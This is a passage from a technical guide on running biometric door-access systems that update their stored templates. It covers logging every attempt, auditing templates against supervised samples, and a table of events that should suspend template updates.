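The provenance record described earlier covers only the samples that enter a template, but monitoring also requires a record of those left out. ISO/IEC recommends that systems under test automatically log every attempt, with the claimed identity and the comparison and quality scores. The same log is useful in service. An updating system should also log whether it stored the sample and, if not, which rule excluded it. The operator can then tell a user who rarely logs in from one whose samples the system keeps discarding.

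For each template, the log should show the date of the last supervised sample, the number of updates since then, and the distance from the enrolment anchor.

An operator can't tell from logs alone whether a stored sample belongs to the owner, so it should check some templates against new samples taken under supervision. If a company with 1,000 employees checks 300 templates at random and finds no wrong samples, it can be 95% confident that at most eight of the 1,000 templates contain one, provided the checks are accurate.

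Some events justify suspending updates before anyone knows whether a template has suffered.

| Event | Whose updates stop | When they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Lost badge, leaked passcode, or a report that somebody else got in | That person's | After staff have compared the template with a supervised sample |
| Repeated detector alarms, or a template at its anchor limit | That person's | After staff have confirmed identity or re-enrolled the person |
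| Many updates in one night or after a long absence | That person's | After the owner has confirmed the attempts |
| New camera, repair or changed lighting | Everyone's at that reader | After test captures by a few staff give normal scores |
| New network, threshold or update rule | Everyone's | After a new test of histories |
| Missing or damaged logs | Everyone's in the affected part of the system | When logging works again; samples from the gap stay out |
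| Error rates or wrong samples above the approved limit | Everyone's | After the operator has found and removed the cause |

A new camera is an awkward case because its first samples are the most useful for updating templates. A few test captures on the first morning are enough to check whether the lens is in focus.

During a suspension, the door stops storing samples but still compares people with their last approved templates. Most adults will notice no difference for months. Staff should re-enrol small children if the suspension lasts much longer than that.
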